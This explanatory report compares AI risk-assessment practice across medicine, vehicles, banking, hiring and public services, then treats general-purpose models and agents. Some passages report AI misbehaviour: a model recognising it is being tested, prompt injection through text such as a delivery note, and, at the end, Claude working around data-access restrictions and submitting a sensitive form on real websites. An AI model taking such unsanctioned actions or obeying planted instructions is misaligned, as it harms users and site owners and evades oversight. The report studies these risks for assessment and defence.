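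Explainability can involve a similar trade-off. Suppose a simpler model can mark where on the image it found a problem, but catches only 93 per cent of collapsed lungs instead of 95. It would miss ten more patients a year, and with the waiting limit in place, about 0.35 more patients would be harmed. The marks might still justify using it, because a hurried radiologist sometimes overlooks a small collapse and dismisses a correct flag. If a wrongly dismissed patient runs at least the same risk as a missed one, the simpler model makes up for its extra misses once its marks prevent ten such dismissals among 465 correct flags, or about 2 per cent. The provider can test whether they do by giving radiologists the same scans with and without the marks.

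## How the assessment differs between medicine, vehicles, banking, hiring and public services

The provider of the X-ray tool can settle most of its trade-offs by counting harmed patients, but few other providers can do this. A credit model harms people by refusing them loans that they would have repaid, and this harm can't be observed directly, as an injury can. Each field built its assessment methods around the harm its practitioners worried about most, usually long before it used AI, and those methods still determine what evidence reviewers ask for.

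### Medicine

ISO 14971, the standard behind the P1 × P2 calculation, mainly covers injury to patients, staff and other people, but also damage to property and the environment. Manufacturers have to show that their device poses no unacceptable risk and that its benefits outweigh the overall residual risk. The X-ray tool's provider can support the second claim by comparing the 3.4 patients harmed a year with the 20 previously harmed by delay.

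ISO published its guidance on applying the standard to machine learning in June 2026. It adds no new process or requirements. The final draft separates the acceptance criteria for the model, such as a minimum sensitivity, from the criteria for acceptable risk. A manufacturer should set the model's criteria at the start too. The team should include people who understand machine learning, IT security, testing, usability and the clinical workflow, such as how a radiology department works at night.

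The FDA, the US agency that authorises medical devices, recommended in draft guidance in January 2025 that manufacturers submit a risk management file and consult ISO 14971 when preparing it. It also recommended that they give a confidence interval with every performance figure and report separate results for important groups, generally including those defined by patient characteristics, hospital site and equipment. A reviewer would therefore see that the X-ray tool catches 85 per cent of collapsed lungs on bedside scans and 97.5 per cent on other scans.

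The FDA also asks whether the test data are independent of the training data, for instance by coming from different hospitals, and whether the manufacturer kept them away from the developers. Manufacturers may clean their training data, but they should process test data only in ways that match real use. A manufacturer that removed blurred bedside images from its test would probably report a higher sensitivity for the same tool.

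That guidance is still a draft. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year include finalising it and drafting advice on generative AI. The FDA has so far mostly asked questions about generative AI, and its August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, proposes no policy. The law firm Covington (2026) notes that the paper follows meetings of the agency's advisory committee on digital health in November 2024 and November 2025, and that the FDA is seeking views on how to evaluate and regulate such devices. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, quotes the agency's concern that these devices may have too many possible inputs and outputs for representative testing to be practical.

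Many devices already on sale have less supporting evidence than the draft recommends. Nearly all AI devices in the United States reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This route does not require prospective testing on people, as Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) note in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. They studied 950 devices and found 182 recall events involving 60 of them. According to MedTech Dive, about 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and devices without clinical validation were more likely to be recalled.

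Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026) found a similar pattern among 903 devices, where those missing information about clinical studies were more likely to be recalled. Neither study proves that better trials would have prevented the recalls, since companies that skip trials may be less careful in other ways too. But a reviewer who finds no clinical study in the file has good reason to examine the rest more closely.

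The records company Epic supplied hundreds of American hospitals with software that included a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on about 38,000 hospital stays. It missed 67 per cent of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18 per cent of all patients, and only about one alert in eight was correct. Epic had reported much better performance. The researchers needed only their hospital's own records for the test, so other hospitals could have done the same before switching the model on.

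### Road vehicles

Car makers assess physical injury to people inside and outside the vehicle, and they divide the work according to whether something has broken. ISO 26262 covers faults in electrical and electronic systems, such as a failed sensor or a programming error. Engineers rate each hazardous event on three scales:

- severity, from S1 to S3;
- exposure, from E1 to E4, meaning how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous;
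- controllability, from C1 to C3, meaning how hard it would be for the driver or others to avoid the harm.

The standard combines the ratings in a table that amounts to adding the three numbers. A total of 10 gives the strictest *automotive safety integrity level*, D. Totals of 9, 8 and 7 give C, B and A, and anything lower needs only ordinary quality management. Engineers might rate unwarranted full braking on a motorway S3, E4 and C3, which adds up to 10 and gives level D.

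The total does not include the probability of the fault itself. Exposure and controllability correspond roughly to P2 in medicine, while the safety level determines how small the equivalent of P1 has to be and how much care the engineers must take. This approach suits hardware and conventional software better than it suits a trained model, which can run exactly as coded and still mistake a lorry for the sky. When there is no driver to correct the car, the engineers can also rarely justify a good rating for controllability.

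ISO 21448 deals with harm that occurs without a fault. For example, a camera may work as designed and still fail to pick out a pedestrian against a low sun. Engineers sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. Testing and road experience reveal unknown scenarios, and the engineers then address the hazardous ones by redesigning the system or restricting its operational design domain. The hardest part is arguing that few unknown hazards remain.

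ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually cited as ISO/PAS 8800, is a further document for AI components. It covers unwanted behaviour of the whole vehicle caused by inadequate model outputs as well as by errors. It focuses on machine learning and describes properties of AI systems that a manufacturer can use to argue that no unreasonable risk remains. It gives no detailed instructions for particular techniques such as deep neural networks.

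Manufacturers of driverless cars present their risk assessment in a *safety case*, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) defines as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to go on the market. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a United Nations forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026 and built them around the safety case. Manufacturers need an audited safety management system for the whole life of the product, and their simulators must meet strict credibility standards, according to UN News (2026). The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), and manufacturers must keep monitoring their vehicles after release.

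The rules set no single score that a car has to reach, and there is a statistical reason to be cautious about one. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it was no deadlier than American drivers. Those drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and the rule of three divides 3 by that rate to give about 275 million miles. A major software update could make much of that mileage irrelevant. But a safety case leaves more to the judgement of the authority reading it than a score would, and a confident argument can hide a weak test. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (FIA, 2026) welcomes the rules as a beginning, not as definitive validation of the technology.

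In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions, which it could have used to predict her path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians away from a crossing. They had also delayed emergency braking by one second in case of false alarms, and relied on a human operator, who was looking at her phone.

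No component had failed, so a search only for component faults would have missed most of this. A list of foreseeable road situations would surely have included a person crossing in the wrong place. The case also suggests that a human monitor is a weak control for a system that rarely needs one.

### Banking and credit

Banks worry about *model risk*. Since April 2026, the main American text on it has been the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued with two other regulators to replace its 2011 letter, SR 11-7. The guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences from a model, so under this definition a model that wrongly refuses good borrowers matters mostly because it may cost the bank money.

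The bank starts with an inventory of its models. A model's *materiality* depends on its exposure, for instance the size of the loan portfolio that it affects, and on its purpose. The more material the model, the more rigorous the checks. Validation has three parts:

- *conceptual soundness*: whether the design, assumptions and data make sense;
- *outcomes analysis*: whether the predictions match what later happened;
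- *ongoing monitoring*: whether the model still works as customers and markets change.

The Federal Reserve also expects "effective challenge", meaning criticism from competent, independent experts with enough standing in the bank to get a model changed. Banks should look at risks across models too, because models that share data or an assumption can fail together. They should validate models from outside vendors even if the code is secret.

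The new guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the regulators say they won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They expect it to matter most for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It doesn't cover generative AI or AI agents, though the consultancy KPMG (2026) reports that the regulators plan to ask for information about them. The regulators also withdrew a 1997 examination guide on credit scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

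An independent review can provide little challenge, as JPMorgan Chase found in 2012. SR 11-7, the US guidance on model risk, had been in force since April 2011 when the bank's London investment office adopted a new model for estimating how much it could lose on a bad day. The bank's reviewers noticed that staff were copying data between spreadsheets by hand, but approved the model after limited testing. According to the bank's own inquiry, one spreadsheet formula divided by the sum of two rates instead of their average, which halved the result and made the market look calmer than it was. The office lost more than $6 billion that year, although the model was only one of several causes.

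In the European Union, credit scoring of individuals is on the Annex III list, and lenders that use it also have to assess its effect on applicants' fundamental rights. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German agency SCHUFA that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision under the GDPR if lenders draw strongly on it, so an agency is not exempt from responsibility just because a bank makes the formal decision. From 20 November 2026, consumers whom a lender assesses automatically can ask for human intervention, an explanation and a review under the new Consumer Credit Directive.

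A reviewer who follows the American guidance would check how many borrowers defaulted in each band of scores. One who applies EU law would also ask whether a refused applicant could understand the reason and get a mistake corrected, and a bank whose scores predict defaults well could still fail that test.

### Hiring

In hiring, the main harm is unequal access to work, and the usual method of assessment is the *bias audit*. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law that requires one for many automated hiring tools. An independent auditor calculates an *impact ratio*, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. For tools that only score candidates, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The audit covers sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two, but not age or disability. The law requires employers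 to publish a summary of the audit but sets no minimum ratio. Compliance with the law has been patchy.

Since 1978, American regulators have used 0.8 as a rule of thumb for the minimum ratio between groups' selection rates. The hypothetical CV-ranking tool, with a ratio of 0.67, would fall below this minimum even if the gap arose only because women and men had applied for different kinds of job. Conversely, a tool that favours men for technical jobs and women for office jobs may have an overall ratio of 1.

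The ratio is also unreliable when there are few applicants. If an employer shortlists two of ten women and three of ten men, the ratio is again 0.67, but shortlisting one more woman would make the rates equal. A reviewer should therefore ask for results by type of job, with a confidence interval for each.

The ratio is only the first step in the legal argument. In the United States, an employer whose selection method disadvantages a protected group must show that the method is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The useful evidence is a *validation study*, which compares applicants' scores with their later performance at work. In April 2025 the president ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases that rest on unequal outcomes, but applicants can still sue. EU law applies a similar test under its rules on indirect discrimination, and the AI Act also places duties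 on the provider before anyone applies for a job.

Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had trained an experimental hiring tool on ten years of CVs, most of them from men. By 2015 its engineers had realised that the tool marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. They made it neutral to those terms but could not be sure that it would not discriminate in other ways, and the company disbanded the team. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. An impact ratio alone would have shown the gap between men and women but not its cause. The engineers found the cause because they could examine the model itself, which an outside auditor often can't do.

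### Public services

When a public office scores people for possible benefit fraud, it can harm them before it makes any decision, because an investigation intrudes on a family's privacy and the office may stop payments while it investigates. The relevant rules include data protection and equality law, the AI Act, and the ordinary duty of public bodies to give reasons for their decisions. The usual method is an impact assessment. In the Netherlands, this is often a questionnaire on human rights and algorithms that Utrecht University developed for the government in 2021.

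The Dutch government wanted such a questionnaire after its tax authority had for years wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of misusing childcare benefits. The authority demanded the money back, often the full amount for a small mistake. It used a self-learning model to help select applications for checks, and one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

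The model was only part of the cause. Harsh repayment rules and officials who ignored complaints ruined families that the model had wrongly selected, so a test of the model's accuracy would not have revealed most of the harm's severity. In a separate case in February 2020, a court in The Hague stopped SyRI, a government system that combined personal data to detect fraud. The court found that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because outsiders could not check how the system worked.

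Fraud models also tend to produce data that seems to confirm their predictions. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 benefit claims, of which 50 are wrong. If an office checks 400 claims at random in the first district and 100 in the second, it will find about 20 wrong claims in the first and 5 in the second. A model that learns from these totals will rate the first district as four times as risky, and the office will send even more investigators there. The best evidence for a reviewer is a random sample of claims that the office checks regardless of their risk scores.

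Amsterdam later tried to do better with a model called Smart Check, which selected welfare applications for investigation. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper *Trouw* described the project in 2025. The developers left out nationality, sex and age, but tests showed that the model still wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than others. They reweighted the training data, which reduced this bias. In a live trial in 2023, however, the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating, and the city abandoned it.

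The city ended up without a product, but the assessment succeeded because officials compared the model with caseworkers in a live trial and were willing to stop the project. Such checks were not yet routine elsewhere. When the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine government algorithms in 2022, only three met its basic requirements.

### The fields side by side

| Field | Harm that counts | Main rules and standards | Customary method | Evidence a reviewer wants |
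|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Injury to patients and staff | ISO 14971 and its machine-learning guidance; medical-device law | Probability and severity of harm, weighed against benefit | Tests on independent patients, by group, with intervals |
| Road vehicles | Injury to people in and around the car | ISO 26262, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800; UN rules | Safety levels, scenario analysis and a safety case | Simulation, track and road tests; an audited safety system |
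| Banking | Loss to the bank; in the EU also unfair refusal | US model risk guidance; AI Act, GDPR and consumer credit law | Validation with effective challenge | Predictions against outcomes; reasons for refusals |
| Hiring | Unequal access to work | Discrimination law; New York's audit law; AI Act | Bias audit | Selection rates by group and job; proof that scores predict performance |
| Public services | Wrongful suspicion, refusal or repayment | Equality, data protection and administrative law; AI Act | Impact assessment | Random checks, error rates by group, a working appeal route |

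### What carries over and what does not

Assessment procedures transfer fairly well between fields. Every field benefits from a clear statement of purpose, criteria set before the results are known and test data that the developers haven't seen. Banks' practice of effective challenge would suit a hospital supplier whose safety engineer reports to the head of sales, and a benefits office that had to write a safety case would have to explain why its evidence supports its conclusion. Amsterdam compared its system with caseworkers for the same reason that a driverless car is compared with human drivers.

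Measures of harm from one area are often hard to apply in another. Police and insurers record vehicle crashes, and distance is a standard unit, so two fleets can be compared by their crashes per kilometre, provided they drive on similar roads. Wrongly refused benefits have no comparable measure, because someone has to apply the law to the case to establish that the refusal was wrong, and that usually happens only if the person appeals.

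Suppose an office refuses 10,000 applications, 300 of them wrongly, and one in ten of the wrongly refused people appeals and wins. If the office counts only successful appeals as errors, it records 30, a rate of 0.3 per cent instead of 3. If it then makes its letters harder to understand and appeals halve, its recorded error rate halves too. A better method is to have experienced caseworkers decide a random sample of the refusals again. If they find 9 errors in 300 refusals, the estimate is 3 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 1.6 to 5.6 per cent.

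Even that figure doesn't summarize risk as well as a crash rate does, because it doesn't show who was affected or how badly. The 300 errors might fall on people at random or mostly on one nationality, and the law treats those cases very differently. The harm may also range from losing a small supplement to losing a family home. An office would have to report this information alongside the rate, and it still could not offset wrongful refusals with faster payments to everyone else.

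A related problem is that a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, and an employer never learns how well rejected applicants would have worked. The X-ray provider does eventually learn which unflagged patients had a collapsed lung, because a radiologist reads every scan. In banking and hiring, outcomes analysis covers only the people whom the system or its users accepted, so a model can look accurate for years while it turns away good applicants. The remedy is to accept or review some people regardless of their score, which costs money and, for a lender, leads to some bad loans.

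What an AI system can safely fall back on when it fails also differs by field. A car that can't determine its position can often stop, and an X-ray that the tool can't process can stay in the queue. A benefits office's equivalent would usually be to keep paying until a person has reviewed the case. Many offices instead withhold payment until then, because they count overpayments as losses but consider it cautious to delay a payment.

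### One general standard or several

The draft European standard prEN 18228 applies the same process to all high-risk systems. Its supporters can point out that many problems of machine learning are the same across fields. Test data leak into training, models perform worse on rare groups, and users trust the system's output too much, whether they drive cars or approve loans. A supplier that sells one model to banks and employers would also prefer to learn one set of terms and keep one kind of documentation.

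The stronger argument for a general standard is that sector standards leave gaps. Recruitment software has no equivalent of ISO 14971, and a sector's own standard may protect the wrong party, as model risk guidance does when it covers only the bank's losses. Sector guidance can also leave out the newest systems, and both ISO's medical guidance and the American banking guidance exclude generative AI. A general standard at least requires the provider to write down what could go wrong.

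Those who prefer separate standards reply that a general one has to stay abstract. It cannot set a failure rate for brakes, or specify which patients to test or which gap between women and men needs an explanation. prEN 18228 takes some definitions from medical-device publications, but a device maker would still have to check two texts against each other. Preparing duplicate files can take experts away from testing. A reviewer who knows radiology will also probably spot a bad test set sooner than a generalist.

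The conflict may be smaller in practice than either side suggests. The AI Act lets providers include its risk management in procedures that other EU laws already require. When the European Banking Authority compared the Act with EU banking and payments law in 2025, it found no significant contradictions, though it expected that fitting the two together would take some work. This finding concerns the wording of the rules and is little evidence of whether banks and their supervisors will apply both well.

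The most sensible arrangement seems to be a general standard that sets the process and the minimum range of harms to assess, with each sector adding its own scales, tests and, where the evidence allows, numerical limits. Sector rules should be able to change how a provider measures harm, but not which people it must consider. A bank, for example, could keep its model inventory and validation team, but the team would have to start checking what happens to rejected applicants.

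## General-purpose models and agents

Hospitals, lenders and benefits offices measure harm differently, but each can say what its system is for. The developer of a *general-purpose AI model* usually can't, because the model can perform many different tasks and firms can build it into many different applications. The same model may rank CVs for one company and summarise medical records for another. Any intended purpose the developer states is broad, such as "helping people with text and images".

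"Helping people with text and images" is too broad a purpose to start an assessment from. The X-ray team noticed the hazard of patients lying flat because its description had to specify postures. A team that starts from such a broad purpose has no patients, staff or queue to think about, and no current practice to compare its results with. Khlaaf argues that general-purpose models have too many possible applications for anyone to evaluate their safety without first defining a setting. The AI Act addresses this by splitting the work between the model's developer and the firms that build applications on it.

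### Dividing the work

A reasonable rule is that whoever has the information or the ability to deal with a risk should assess it. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), a voluntary guide that follows the structure of the NIST framework, divides tasks in this way. It expects the model's developer to give application builders the information they need, and the builders to use it and ask for more if necessary. For a CV-ranking tool built on a general-purpose model, the exchange might look like this:

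| Information | Who has it | Why the other side needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Languages and kinds of text in the tests | Model developer | The tool's builder can see that nobody tested Portuguese CVs |
| Known weaknesses, such as inventing facts | Model developer | The builder adds them to its list of hazards |
| Date and content of each update | Model developer | The builder retests the tool before switching versions |
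| How employers use the ranking | Tool's builder | The developer learns which uses to test |
| Errors and incidents | Tool's builder | The developer can correct a fault that may affect other products |

The AI Act requires the developer to keep documentation up to date and make it available to builders, but no general document will contain the model's error rate on applications for warehouse jobs in Lisbon. The builder has to measure that itself, even if the model did very well in its developer's tests.

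*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts who should address various AI risks. They assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI, nearly as much to governments, regulators and standards bodies, and a moderate amount at most to users and affected people. These are opinions, but they fit the table, since a job applicant, for example, has none of the information in it.

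### When the builder becomes a provider

Article 25 of the AI Act sets out when a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party takes on a provider's duties, according to Springlex's online copy of the provision, *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain*. Any of them becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one already on the market, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

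For general-purpose models, a change of purpose matters most. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a company that uses a licensed general-purpose chat system to produce a ranked shortlist from a job description and a batch of CVs. This use makes the company the provider of a high-risk system, even though it has not altered the model.

Suppose an employer gives all its staff a general-purpose assistant. Some people in human resources use it to summarise CVs, and a few ask it to compare candidates systematically. Schnurr finds it uncertain whether this makes the employer a provider, and warns that a low threshold could turn many deployers into providers. But a high threshold would let an employer use the assistant to rank applicants without anyone assessing the risk. The best test is probably whether the output influences who gets the job, which is how the Commission's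 draft guidelines treat the Article 6(3) exception. An employer that wants to stay below the threshold would then have to tell its staff what they may not ask the assistant to do, and check periodically that they comply.

Updates are also difficult to assess. If a vendor replaces the model inside a CV-ranking tool, whether the tool needs a new assessment depends largely on whether the original one allowed for such a change. A general-purpose system has no original assessment of this kind to compare with. Even an update that the original assessment allowed for can cause problems in other systems. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one system to score patients' surgical risk, and a second system uses those scores to set alarm thresholds on the ward. When the first system's vendor recalibrates the scores, the alarms may become less reliable even though the alarm system itself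 hasn't changed. The hospital may be the only party that knows the two systems are connected.

### The Code of Practice

Developers of the most advanced models have further duties because their models may pose *systemic risk*. Such risk arises specifically from these models' capabilities, is large enough to affect the EU market significantly, and can spread through the many products built on them. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them took effect a year later, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

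The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice offers developers a voluntary way to meet these duties. The relevant chapter is online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, with a statement by the experts who led the drafting. They wrote the chapter for an expected 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years.

Sources disagree about what a company gains by following the Code. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes the benefit as a presumption of conformity with the Act. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) argues that the Act lets developers rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance but reserves the presumption for harmonised standards, which do not yet exist for these models. The second reading fits the Act's wording better.

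Under the Code, a developer has to complete a full assessment before it releases a model. It begins by *identifying* systemic risks. Four are always on the list:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks;
- loss of human control over the model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

The developer must also look for others, including risks to public health and fundamental rights, and write scenarios for each risk it identifies.

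The developer then *analyses* each risk. It collects evidence that does not depend on the model, such as incident data and expert interviews, and tests what the model can do and tends to do. It then uses *risk modelling* to trace the paths by which the model could lead to harm. Finally, it estimates the probability and severity of the harm. The Code accepts estimates in the form of a probability distribution, a single word such as "moderate", or a cell in a risk matrix. The last option has the weaknesses that Cox found in matrices.

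To decide on *acceptance*, the developer sets measurable tiers for each of the four listed risks, defined mainly by what the model can do. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The developer has to explain how the tiers keep the risk acceptable and add a safety margin, for instance because testing may have missed some of the model's capabilities. If the risk is not acceptable, the developer has to withhold or restrict the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. METR (2025) has published a sample policy that follows these steps and that anyone may copy freely.

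The tiers work like the X-ray provider's acceptability criteria, and they have the same weakness, because the company that wants to release the model also sets them. The Code tries to compensate by dividing responsibility inside the company. Under Commitment 8, the developer must assign four responsibilities:

- **Oversight:** for example, a committee of the board supervises the whole process.
- **Ownership:** executives who run research or products manage the risks that their own work creates.
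- **Support and monitoring:** another executive, such as a chief risk officer, helps with the assessment and checks on it. To benefit from the Code's presumption that the company has met this measure, this person must not also run research or products.
- **Assurance:** someone such as the head of internal audit tells the board whether the process is adequate.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) focuses on this allocation because it considers it the area most in need of clarification. It interprets the four responsibilities based on their wording, context and purpose, compares them with practice in other safety-critical industries, and gives developers a checklist. Separating the responsibilities resembles the "effective challenge" that banks are supposed to provide. JPMorgan's reviewers also had that role and still approved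 a faulty spreadsheet, so assigning responsibilities does little unless the chief risk officer can delay a release.

### What risk modelling still lacks

The Code calls for "state of the art" risk modelling but does not define it. After a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on what the state of the art is. Some of them helped develop the two methods the paper compares, so they had little reason to exaggerate the methods' defects.

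In one method, by Murray and others, analysts estimate how often somebody attempts an attack, how likely each step is to succeed, and how much damage follows, first without the AI model and then with it. Suppose that criminals attempt a five-step cyberattack 100 times a year, and that each step succeeds half the time. All five steps succeed in 0.5⁵ of the attempts, so about 3 attacks a year succeed. Suppose also that experts think a new model is equally likely to make no difference or to raise the success rate of a step to 70 per cent.

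Each step has an average success rate of 60 per cent, so if the analyst treats the steps as independent, the estimate is 100 × 0.6⁵, or about 8 attacks. But an AI model that helps with one step will probably help with the others, in which case there will be either 3 attacks or 17, with an average of 10. The average is only a quarter higher, but the analyst now has to plan for an even chance of 17 attacks, which looked very unlikely before. Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models assume independence and rarely justify it. A risk model with ten uncertain quantities has 45 pairs that could be related.

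Capability tests are weak inputs to risk assessment. They show whether a model can do something, but provide little evidence of how often people will use it to cause harm. Many tests are now so easy that they no longer distinguish between models, and a model may recognise that it is being tested. Most risk models also assume that attackers and defenders never change their tactics.

Limited coverage of scenarios may be the most serious gap for acceptance decisions. Analysts can study only a few scenarios, so the total risk they estimate is often a lower bound. That is good enough for comparing two safeguards, but not for showing that a model is safe enough to release.

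Analysts also cannot easily check the results of these risk models. Insurers compare flood models with records of past floods, but the catastrophes in question here have not happened. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking parts of a risk model instead. For instance, a trial that gives only some novices access to an AI model can test one of the success rates used in the risk model. They also recommend building several risk models with different assumptions. If the same safeguard ranks first in all of them, a developer can reasonably adopt it even when the estimates of total damage differ widely.

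### Assessing the model or the system

Khlaaf would avoid much of this by assessing whole systems in a defined setting. She extends the concept of an operational design domain from automated driving to AI in general, and proposes that developers look for hazards inside that domain.

The proposal works well for the CV-ranking tool. Its builder can define the domain by language, country and type of job, test the tool on CVs from each, and make it refuse anything else. The proposal works less well for a chat assistant open to the public, because the domain would have to include nearly everything people write about. Stating a narrower domain in the terms of service would not change what users do. The proposal is weakest against deliberate misuse, since someone who wants help with a cyberattack will ignore the domain or look for a product without one.

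The case for testing a model's capabilities before anyone knows its uses is strongest for harms such as cyberattacks. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a list of research priorities drawn up with more than 100 conference participants, treats capability thresholds as useful triggers for action. A model that could substantially help people carry out cyberattacks might pose an unacceptable risk whatever products its customers plan to build. Testing only once those products exist can also be too late, because a developer cannot recall copies of a model that the public has downloaded. And if 1,000 firms build on a flawed model, it takes less work for the developer to find the flaw once than for each firm to search for it, particularly because most of the firms cannot test the model without its safeguards.

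Jackson and colleagues object that capabilities are sources of risk, not risks in themselves. In the terms used for the X-ray tool, a capability test identifies a hazard but doesn't estimate P1 or P2. A developer that relies only on such tests may restrict a model that would have done little harm, or release one that does harm in an unremarkable way that no test for dangerous capabilities would reveal, such as by ranking women's CVs lower.

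Capability tests therefore help the developer decide whether to release a model, and to whom, but deciding whether a particular use is acceptable requires an assessment of the system. Under the Code, developers mainly assess the model, but they should also consider the software that others may foreseeably build with it. The harder problem is that people who build products on the model may assume the developer's favourable report covers their products too.

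### Agents

An *AI agent* plans and carries out a task in several steps, acting on its surroundings with little or no human supervision. It might search a database, send emails or make payments through accounts that someone has given it access to. The X-ray tool can only move a scan in a queue, but an agent can do anything its accounts allow, including things nobody anticipated.

This makes it harder to classify systems by intended purpose, as the AI Act does. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that the Commission's draft guidelines cover agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose, but Schnurr describes a harder case. An agent connected to all of a company's systems might start sorting job applications because that helped it finish another task, even though nobody had decided to use it for recruitment. He considers Article 25 poorly suited to a purpose that emerges from the agent's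 own behaviour.

To assess an agent, a team can start by listing the actions it can take. For each action, the team records the permission that allows it, the harm it could do and whether anyone could undo that harm. The team then applies the ordinary methods of finding hazards to each action. This approach is consistent with the Code, which names access to tools and the level of human oversight among the sources of risk and counts harm that is hard to reverse as a sign of systemic risk.

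An agent that handles refunds for an online shop can harm the shop's customers, but Article 9 does not apply to it because Annex III does not list refunds.

| Action | Permission | What could go wrong | Can the shop undo it? | Risk control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Read customer records | The agent opens a stranger's record and quotes from it | No, once someone has read it | Open only the verified customer's record |
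| Send an email | Write from the shop's address | It tells a violent former partner where a customer now lives | No | Never include addresses |
| Refund the original card | Pay up to €100 | It pays the same claim twice | Usually | Limit per order |
| Change the account for refunds | Edit payment details | It believes a thief who poses as the customer | Yes, until money goes out | A person approves |
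| Refuse a refund | Close the request | It misreads the rules and keeps money that a customer needs | Yes, if anyone notices | A person checks a random sample |
| Block a customer suspected of fraud | Suspend accounts | It treats an honest customer as a criminal | Partly | The agent may only recommend it |

Looking up an order and sending an email could do the gravest harm in the table, and that harm can't be undone, even though these actions cost nothing and sound harmless. The shop's managers would probably worry most about the payments, but paying twice costs only the shop and is fairly easy to correct. Whether the agent needs approval should therefore depend on how reversible an action is and whom it could hurt, not just on how much money it moves.

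Actions can also be dangerous in combination. If the agent is allowed to change the account that receives refunds and also to pay refunds, a thief needs to persuade it to do one and then the other. Six actions give 6 × 5 = 30 ordered pairs of different actions, which a team can check in an afternoon. It can't check every longer sequence, so removing a permission is safer than trying to foresee each use of it. The thief may not even have to write to the agent as a customer, because any text the agent reads, such as a delivery note, can contain instructions that it mistakes for the shop's.

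Small error rates add up over a long task. If a refund takes eight steps and the agent gets each one right 99 per cent of the time, it completes about 92 per cent of requests without an error (0.99⁸), assuming the errors are independent. At 600 requests a day, about 46 would contain at least one error. Most of these errors may be trivial, but the agent works so quickly that serious ones can accumulate before anyone notices. If an update led the agent to refuse 30 valid claims a day, a shop that checked weekly would find the fault after 210 refusals. It could still pay those customers if its logs recorded the reason for each decision.

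Having a person approve every action an agent takes is a weak safeguard. At 30 seconds each, 600 approvals a day take five hours, and the reviewer will soon approve everything without checking. If the reviewer sees only requests that involve a new account or suspected fraud, and there are 12 of these a day, they can spend five minutes on each and finish in an hour.

Several companies may share responsibility for the agent. *Delegation Rights* (2026), an economic analysis of agents that act on other companies' platforms, proposes assigning each risk to whoever can best prevent, monitor or control it. The agent's provider would be responsible for actions outside the agent's authority, missing logs, and failure to stop when someone withdraws permission. The refund agent's provider would therefore have to build a way to stop it. The platform would be responsible for negligent security and for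 turning away approved agents without good reason. The paper offers this as a principle and does not derive a single liability rule.

### Testing as a hazard

Before release, the provider has to find out what the agent does with its permissions. Testing this on real accounts or websites can itself cause harm. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes cases in which the company's model Claude took unintended actions on real websites, such as submitting a sensitive form and working around restrictions on access to data. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact and considered these cases much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September.

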